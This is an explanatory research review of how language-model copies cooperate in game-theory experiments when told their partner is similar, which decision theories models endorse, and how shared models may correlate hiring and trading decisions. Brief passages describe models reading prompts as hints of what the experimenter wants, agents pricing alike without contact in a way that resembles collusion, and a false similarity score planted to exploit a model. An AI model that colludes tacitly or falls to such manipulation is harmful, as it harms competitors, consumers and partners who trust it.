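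The comparison also has to be made one prompt at a time. In the prisoner's dilemmas of *GT-HARMBENCH*, two instances of GPT-5.2 both cooperated in 59% of the stories and both defected in 21%, so the model cooperated in about 69% of its answers. Two independent answers at that rate would both be cooperative about 48% of the time (0.69²). The 11-point excess arises because some stories elicit cooperation from both instances and others from neither. Within a single story, the two answers are separate draws, so the excess isn't evidence of coordination.

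In repeated games, the rates also have to come from the same history of moves. Llama-3-70B always cooperates with its copies, but that rate should not be used to predict what it does after several defections by Llama-3-8B. Both models can see the record of past moves, so each model's moves depend on what the other has done.

If an excess remains after these corrections, the players either share a source of randomness or respond to clues about each other. An experimenter can tell these apart by keeping the model, role, prompt and history the same and changing only what the player learns about its partner.

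## What models do when told that their partner is similar or identical

Several research groups have kept a game the same and changed only what they told a model about its partner. Some told the model it was playing itself, and others gave it a percentage for how similarly the two players decide. Many models cooperate more after such a message, and there are three main explanations for this.

A model told that its partner is similar may cooperate because it expects the partner's choice to match its own, so that cooperating can earn it more. Its response should then depend on the payoffs and on how strongly the two choices are correlated, but not on what the partner is called. The model may instead cooperate out of loyalty, caring about a copy's payoff because it is a copy. In that case, it should treat a copy better than a stranger that decides in the same way. A third possibility is that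 the model takes the mention of similarity as a hint that the experimenter wants cooperation. If so, it should respond even when the information doesn't help it predict the partner's choice.

### Playing against one's own name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public-goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a pool, which grows by 60% before the players share it equally. With two players, each contributed point lowers its owner's total by 0.2 points and raises the partner's by 0.8. If one player contributes 8 points and the other 2, the first ends the round with 10 points and the second with 16.

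In one condition, the researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent. In the other, they named the model itself as the partner, telling GPT-4o, for example, that it was playing GPT-4o. They also told each model to prioritize collective welfare, told it to prioritize its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

In the first two studies, the claim about the partner was false. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In the first study, the models explained their reasoning before each contribution and received a reminder every round of whom they were supposedly playing. In the second, the researchers reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number.

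The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when its partner shared its name, in games where both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Study | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
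| GPT-4o | 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models with the selfish instruction gave more to a supposed copy, and models with the collective instruction gave less. Loyalty would have raised contributions under both. Long and Teplica suggest that the name made models think about an opponent with the same abilities, which could make a cooperative player wary. A simpler possibility is that the name weakened the effect of the instruction. Contributions can't go below 0 or above 10, so weakening an extreme instruction will tend to move them towards the middle.

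The reminders were one such distraction. In one game, Sonnet 4 counted them for seven rounds in a row and wrote of an "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen rounds, all in games where the partner had Sonnet's own name. In the second study, which had no reminders, the differences were much smaller and no longer varied with the models' instructions. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when told their partner was a copy, whatever their instructions.

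Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instruction, and the study again varied only whether it told the instances that they were playing with copies. With the collective instruction, being told this raised Sonnet 4's contributions by up to 2.5 points and Llama 4's by up to 1.5. It raised Qwen3's only in the first five rounds. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more when told, and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instruction.

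The third study's results can't be compared directly with the first's, because the number of players, the wording and the request for reasoning also changed. The third study reused the second's prompts, in which the model played "against another AI" and had an "opponent" in one condition, but played "with" a partner that shared its name in the other. That friendlier wording may account for some of the extra generosity in the third study, although it didn't make GPT-4o or Sonnet 4 more generous in the second.

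A better test of loyalty is to compare how a model treats a copy with how it treats a stranger that makes the same decisions. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) did this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions matched their own as with a copy whose decisions matched. The researchers conclude that models respond to a copy because they expect it to decide as they do, not because it is a copy. The name of a partner's model may therefore matter mainly as a clue to how the partner will behave.

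In Za and colleagues' study, the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. This would make sense if some models take "rational" to mean choosing the dominant option, while others take it to mean choosing what is best for players who decide alike. A model's behavior in 5 to 10 trial scenarios still explained about half the variation in its later decisions, on average.

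### Similarity as a percentage

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also told the models that both players knew this and that each was independently trying to maximize its own points. The game was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this report. Each model stated its probability of cooperating, ten times for each percentage.

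When told nothing about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as recent models had in *CoopEval*. The table shows what happened as the score rose.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | none at first, then a sharp rise to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | none at first, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
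| Qwen 3.5 27B | none at first, full by the end |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning often included a calculation, but they didn't all interpret the score the same way. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 80% as the chance that both players would choose alike, which made cooperating worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. By that calculation, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the score is above 75%. More often, models assumed that a partner who didn't follow their choice would defect. At a score of 40%, Qwen calculated 0.8 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting,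 and put the threshold at 50%, which is also the threshold in Kundu and colleagues' equilibrium theory.

Changing the payoffs helps show which reading of the score guided the models. Suppose the partner's cooperation is worth 5 instead of 2. If the score is the chance that the partner follows the model's choice, and a partner who doesn't follow it defects, the threshold for cooperating falls to 20%. If the score is the chance that the two choices match, the threshold falls only to 60%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the value to 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or by 10, which leaves both thresholds unchanged, made no real difference.

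More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the theory. Its cooperation rose gradually over several scores when it reasoned little, but it switched abruptly to cooperating at about 50% when it reasoned a lot. These results are good evidence that at least some models calculate from correlation.

GPT-5.4 mini reasoned as a causal decision theorist would. Even at 100% similarity, it compared its two actions against each possible move by the partner and found that defecting earned more. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes treated perfect similarity as a reason to defect. In one reply at 100%, it argued that both players would recognize defection as dominant and so defect. This reasoning, which counters Hofstadter's argument that identical reasoners should cooperate, may explain why Haiku stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores.

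### Where the calculation fails

Results from other games fit the theory less well. In the three-player public-goods game, the threshold is still 50%, but the models cooperated much less. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner contributes with probability ½, both contribute only a quarter of the time. But a player's expected payoff in this game depends only on the expected number of contributors, so a model that calculated correctly would not need both partners to contribute.

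In chicken, two models seemed to read a score of 0% as meaning that the other driver would do the opposite, rather than that the two were unrelated. Gemma always went straight at that score and Gemini did so 30% of the time, reasoning that a completely different driver would swerve. Two instances of Gemma that both received that score would crash every time and lose 10 each. In the stag hunt, low scores made models less willing to hunt stag, although most had hunted it readily when nobody mentioned similarity.

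In Kundu and colleagues' theory, a driver in the game of chicken yields every time only if the other driver is an exact copy. But most models went from yielding about 90% of the time to yielding every time when given almost any similarity score, which suggests that they reacted to the mention of similarity as well as to the number.

The wording of the score also mattered. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar", so that "70% similar" became the equivalent "30% different". Gemini responded to both wordings in much the same way. With the new wording, however, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected.

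In another version, the researchers told the models that someone had calculated a similarity score but it was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some of these games, although they had defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. A model could reasonably guess that an unknown score is high. It could also take the remark as a hint, since an experimenter has little other reason to mention a missing score.

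### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score is useful only if it comes from something relevant to the partner's choice. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from. The sources included exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and a survey of interests with questions such as how much the model would like to drive a bus. The most relevant source compared how the two agents had responded to similarity scores in the same type of game. Two others were worthless because an outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, and the score measured how often the results matched.

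The models barely distinguished between the sources, although the prompt encouraged them to consider carefully how much the test mattered. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 relied on the random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored the random-sequence scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when two random sequences matched perfectly. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

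When the prompt named a source for the score, Haiku's cooperation also stopped collapsing at the highest scores and stayed high from about 60% upwards. This change has little to do with the information itself. A model's reaction to 100% similarity in one prompt may therefore not carry over to one that describes the score in more detail.

### Measuring similarity and then playing

The researchers invented the scores in those experiments so that they could vary them. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues measured how similar five models actually were, then told each pair its score before it played the prisoner's dilemma. They used two kinds of score. The first was the share of 150 questions that the two models answered the same way. For the second, each model read its partner's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers, and judged how similar the partner was to itself.

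With these payoffs, the average payoff minus 1 equals the average rate of cooperation, so their results translate into the following rates.

| Questions used | Cooperation, score from matching answers | Cooperation, score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2% | 62% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
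| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |

The biggest difference was on Humanity's Last Exam. The models gave different answers to many of these hard questions, so their matching scores were low and almost all of them defected. But when the models read one another's explanations, they judged themselves much more similar than their answers indicated. A persuasive explanation may look to a model like its own thinking even when the two models would reach different conclusions.

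None of the scores measures whether a partner will cooperate when the model does. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score in the main test, yet all pairs of models had scores between 62% and 99%, apart from the matching scores on Humanity's Last Exam. A partner that trusts such a score and cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. Since one of the five models never cooperated, the 73% average in the table means that the other four cooperated about 91% of the time.

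Someone could also deliberately give another agent a false score. They could tell it that the two agents are copies so that it cooperates, then have their own agent defect. Howard's MIRROR program avoids this trick by comparing the two programs' code, but a language model that only reads a percentage in its prompt cannot verify the score this way.

### Inferring similarity from past play

Meulemans and colleagues had their agents judge for themselves how similar their partner was, rather than giving them a score. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either the full record of their earlier games with each other or records of how both had played against the same scripted opponents. In simple social dilemmas, agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation.

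Records of play are better evidence of similarity than an unexplained percentage because they show what the partner does in games. But if the records cover games between the two players, the players may cooperate out of ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't require either to treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's. If the records instead show only how each played against the same scripted opponents, the two have no shared past to reward or punish, so reciprocity can't explain cooperation in a single game.

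### Which decision theory models prefer

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions that ask models directly about Newcomb-like decisions. Some test whether a model understands what a decision theory recommends. Others ask for the model's own view, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that can't see its choice. Kundu and colleagues report that more capable models leaned more toward evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

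The label "evidential" may be too narrow for these answers. Emery Cooper, who worked on the questions with Oesterheld, examined 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. Evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer on 13 of them, so answers to those 13 can't be used to tell which of the two theories a model prefers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 replies when asked to name the correct theory.

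Some questions don't cleanly measure which decision theory a model prefers. The discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's evaluation, includes an example. An AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as the causal answer. But a model could prefer evidential decision theory and still see no need for a warning. Cooper counted 16 such questions among those where Opus departed from the evidential answer, so its overall score probably understates its preference for evidential decision theory.

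Training can reverse the trend towards evidential answers, so the trend is not an inevitable result of greater ability. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the standard game, so mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and mutual defection earned each 0.

For each prompt, the experimenters drew 16 replies and calculated each one's average score against the other 15. They reinforced replies that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If half of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, although each reply would earn 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. Each reply's score counts only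 its own payoffs, so the benefit its cooperation brings to other copies raises their scores instead.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as correct. On 130 questions about its views, 24 answers changed from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 changed the other way. The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect efficiently and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the result shows that learning to defect in one kind of game can change a model's answers about decision theory in general.

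Even the trained model's views depended on how it was asked. In 18 of 20 replies, it said that cooperating with a copy is irrational, up from none before training. But when the experimenters asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it said no in all 20 replies. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong, whose members mostly favor cooperating with a copy, led it to reason its way to their view.

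### Correlation, loyalty and suggestion

The strongest evidence that the models calculate is that they start cooperating at a lower score when cooperation becomes more valuable. A model that only wanted to please the experimenter would have no obvious reason to do this. The models' written reasoning also suggests calculation. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify it, and in some settings up to 96% of replies used superrational arguments at high scores. Personal gain was an important consideration at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

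That absence is weaker evidence against loyalty than it seems, because the prompt told the models to maximize their own points, and a model that acted out of loyalty to its copy would have had to disobey. Za and colleagues' comparison of copies and strangers is more informative, and it also counts against loyalty as the main reason.

Suggestion is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a model can calculate payoffs and take a hint from the prompt in the same reply. Kimi did both early in its training, in a game where two vendors could each hold or slash their prices. It first noted that slashing was dominant, then worked out that identical vendors would earn more if both held. But it also wrote that the emphasis on identical copies "is meant to push toward" cooperation, and that many similar puzzles are designed to produce it. It briefly considered that different random seeds might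 make the two choices independent, in which case slashing might be safer, but dismissed this because the prompt stressed how alike the vendors were.

The response to coin tosses also fits suggestion better than sound calculation. But the prompt presented the coin-toss result as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason, so the model may have mistakenly trusted that score and calculated from it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the score predicts nothing about its partner.

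*Cooperation without kindness or strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test to distinguish cooperation based on correlation from cooperation based on identifying with a copy. A player learns that its perfect clone has already cooperated before making its own choice. An evidential player that cares only about its own payoff can infer nothing more about the clone, so it should defect and get 3 instead of 2. A player that counts the clone's payoff as its own should still cooperate, for a total of 4 instead of 3. A functional decision theorist might also cooperate if it thinks the clone cooperated because both run the same rule. Cooperation can therefore rule out ordinary evidential reasoning, but it can't establish that the player identifies with its clone. Both players chose at the same time in Kundu and colleagues' games, so those games don't test this.

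## Evidence from markets and hiring where many users run the same model

Employers and investors rarely disclose which models they use or what their prompts contain, so evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from one hiring vendor's records and from changes in trading when a popular model goes offline. Much of the rest of the debate relies on theory, simulation and official warnings.

### Why firms may share an algorithm and lose by it

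*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The two evaluators make mistakes independently, but firms that both use the algorithm share one ranking and its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which the algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, but both using it leads to worse hires overall than both using their evaluators. This can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator.

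An example from Ballestero and colleagues shows the harm shared mistakes can do. Half the job seekers have high productivity and half have low. Two firms together have jobs for half of all the job seekers. Everyone applies to both firms, and applicants are equally likely to prefer either one. Each firm's AI screener reads either CVs or cover letters. It gives each applicant a score of 1 for high productivity or 0 for low, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Errors from CVs and letters are independent, but two screeners that read the same source make the same errors. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, which it sets so that it fills its jobs.

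If both screeners read CVs, the cut-off is 0.5. It admits 69% of high-productivity applicants and 31% of the others, so 69% of the people hired have high productivity. If one screener reads letters instead, applicants get two separate chances, and the firms can raise their cut-offs to about 1.05. A high-productivity applicant has a 48% chance of clearing each cut-off. Overall, 73% of high-productivity applicants and 27% of the others clear at least one, so 73% of the people hired have high productivity.

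The screeners are in an anti-coordination game. Two copies that each chose a source at random would differ half the time, which gives an average of 71%.

A small change to the example produces Kleinberg and Raghavan's dilemma. Suppose each firm has its own reader with independent errors, and a vendor offers both firms an algorithm whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.83 instead of 1. The table shows the share of high-productivity workers among a firm's hires.

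| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own reader | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reader | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| The shared algorithm | 77.7% | 72.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm in both columns, but when both adopt it, they do slightly worse than they did at the start. The loss disappears if the algorithm's standard deviation is below about 0.82. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare. But a small average loss could still be serious for people every employer rejects.

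### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for large employers. Between 2018 and 2022, 3.4 million people sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of current employees from those of random people in its database. These classifiers are not language models, but they were used in real hiring. On average, they recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection without human review.

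Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that takes into account each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected by every position they applied to than this baseline predicts.

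Identical classifiers explain little of this. Forty-two classifiers were used by more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Different classifiers also received much the same data, because most of the games were common to all positions and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable. If some people suit few of the jobs, separate employers would also reject them repeatedly, much as unrelated models get the same hard exam questions wrong. To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as independence predicts. But the researchers had made the résumés equally appealing, so differences between candidates could not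 produce an excess of such rejections. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from using a single vendor.

Because the classifiers are deterministic, the researchers could also calculate the results of applications that nobody had sent. They ran 939 people through 495 classifiers, and every person passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. Each person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every position they applied to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

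Most evidence on language models in hiring concerns how the models judge applicants, not what employers then do. Houser, Wang and Rao (2026), cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found that models' evaluations of CVs were more alike than those of human-resources professionals. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links biases that models share to differences in how often applicants from different groups are rejected by every model.

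### The financial-stability argument

In a market, one investor's mistake often matters little because another investor makes the opposite mistake. If investors consult the same model, their mistakes may no longer cancel. By the effective-sample-size formula used earlier for forecasts, if any two investors' errors have a correlation of only 0.05, the errors of 10,000 investors average out about as well as those of 20 independent investors. The remaining error affects many assets at once, so investors can't protect themselves by spreading their money across assets.

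Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI could promote herding if many investors acted on the same signal from one underlying model. Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues argued that AI poses a systemic risk in a 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune that herding could follow if only a few major companies provided AI trading platforms. Gensler and Clements were describing a possible danger and did not report measurements of it.

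Using the same model could also make markets work better, up to a point. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* proposes a theory in which investors who use language models bring more information into prices but also make more correlated errors. In this theory, market efficiency rises as adoption spreads, then falls.

### Trading while ChatGPT is offline

Researchers can use unplanned outages to measure a model's effect on markets, because an outage cuts off many investors from the model at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the market. Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) used outages to study cryptocurrency trading, and Ballestero and colleagues cite that study as field evidence that access to generative AI creates monoculture.

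*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. It covers 2,340 stocks popular with retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves). For each stock, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Result during outages |
|---|---|
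| Retail trading volume | 5.6% lower |
| Number of retail trades | 6.3% lower |
| Volatility specific to one firm | 12.1% lower |
| Volatility common to an industry | 20.6% lower |
| Volatility common to the whole market | 27.5% lower |
| Share of price movements that one market-wide factor explains | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% normally |

Stocks moved together less when ChatGPT was unavailable, and their shared volatility fell the most. One would expect both results if ChatGPT normally gives investors similar ideas.

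The evidence on investors' own trades is weaker. If ChatGPT led people to trade in the same direction, the imbalance between retail buying and selling should have been larger when it was available. The imbalance didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was a decrease. It also fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available, which Xiaoxue He interprets as a sign of more similar decisions. But a larger number of independent trades would also reduce the fluctuation, and investors who all bought or sold at the same moment would normally increase it.

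Investors can trade alike because they share a mistake or because they follow the same good advice. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted falling prices over the next few minutes and a recovery within days, which suggests a shared overreaction. Retail buying showed no such reversal. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research with more favorable results. Retail trades came into line with "AI sentiment" soon after ChatGPT's release, and this alignment almost disappeared during outages. ChatGPT also predicted stock returns better than FinBERT, an AI tool that many institutions use.

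Outage studies can also miss part of a model's influence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with the activity of trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, and it rebounded three days later. Bots already running traded as before, since they have to respond within milliseconds, too quickly to consult a language model.

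If many developers ask one model to write a trading bot, the bots may behave alike for as long as they run, including during an outage. Wu measured how many programs operators released and how much they traded, but not how similar their strategies were.

### Findings that point the other way

According to Ballestero and colleagues, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found no evidence that AI made bargaining more uniform than it is between people. Ballestero and colleagues point out that the players had unequal roles and conflicting interests. A buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, so even copies of one model may act differently, as in the Battle of the Sexes. But unequal roles don't fully explain the result, because if every buyer ran one policy and every seller another, the bargains could still end much alike. Differences in what users tell their agents could make the outcomes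 vary.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve had language models trade in a simulated market that earlier researchers had used with people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see previous trades. The models followed earlier trades less often than people did and relied mostly on their own clues.

This is evidence against imitation, but instances of one model can trade alike without imitating anyone. In the experiment, traders who relied on their own information made varied trades because their clues varied. If all the instances read the same news story, relying on that information could lead them all to make the same trade.

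Other simulations also give mixed results. In *Ex Machina*, investors decide when to withdraw money from a fund, and each has more reason to leave if others do. Language models held different beliefs about what would happen, which weakened their coordination. Simple learning algorithms coordinated better but withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated market where similar prompts led to correlated trading, and a study where models copied analysts' ratings. None of the studies it reviews applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

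### Same model, same news, same prompt or an agreement

When many investors buy a stock in the same minute, they may have consulted the same model. They may also have read the same news, used an app that sends the same prompt for all its customers, or agreed to act together.

Outages help separate the model's effect on trading from the effect of news, because news keeps arriving while the model is down. Xiaoxue He found that retail trading fell during outages even after leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements. But the data contain no prompts, answers or individual accounts, so they can't show whether investors received the same advice or whether some switched to another model during the outage.

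Deliberate coordination is hardest to rule out when copies of one model set prices. Two sellers whose agents run the same model may both arrive at a high price without any contact, and their prices would look the same as if they had agreed. Matching prices are therefore not enough to show an agreement, but messages between the sellers or instructions to coordinate would be evidence of one. Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official, said in 2026 that companies should ask whether an AI tool "facilitates coordination with competitors".

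A stronger test would use an outage that affected only one AI provider. If the shared model caused the similarity, that provider's users should act less alike during the outage, while users of other models who saw the same news should not. Researchers could look for such outages in Wu's registry, which covers 17 developers of foundation models. But the blockchain doesn't record which AI service each operator uses, so researchers would need that information from the operators or the AI companies.
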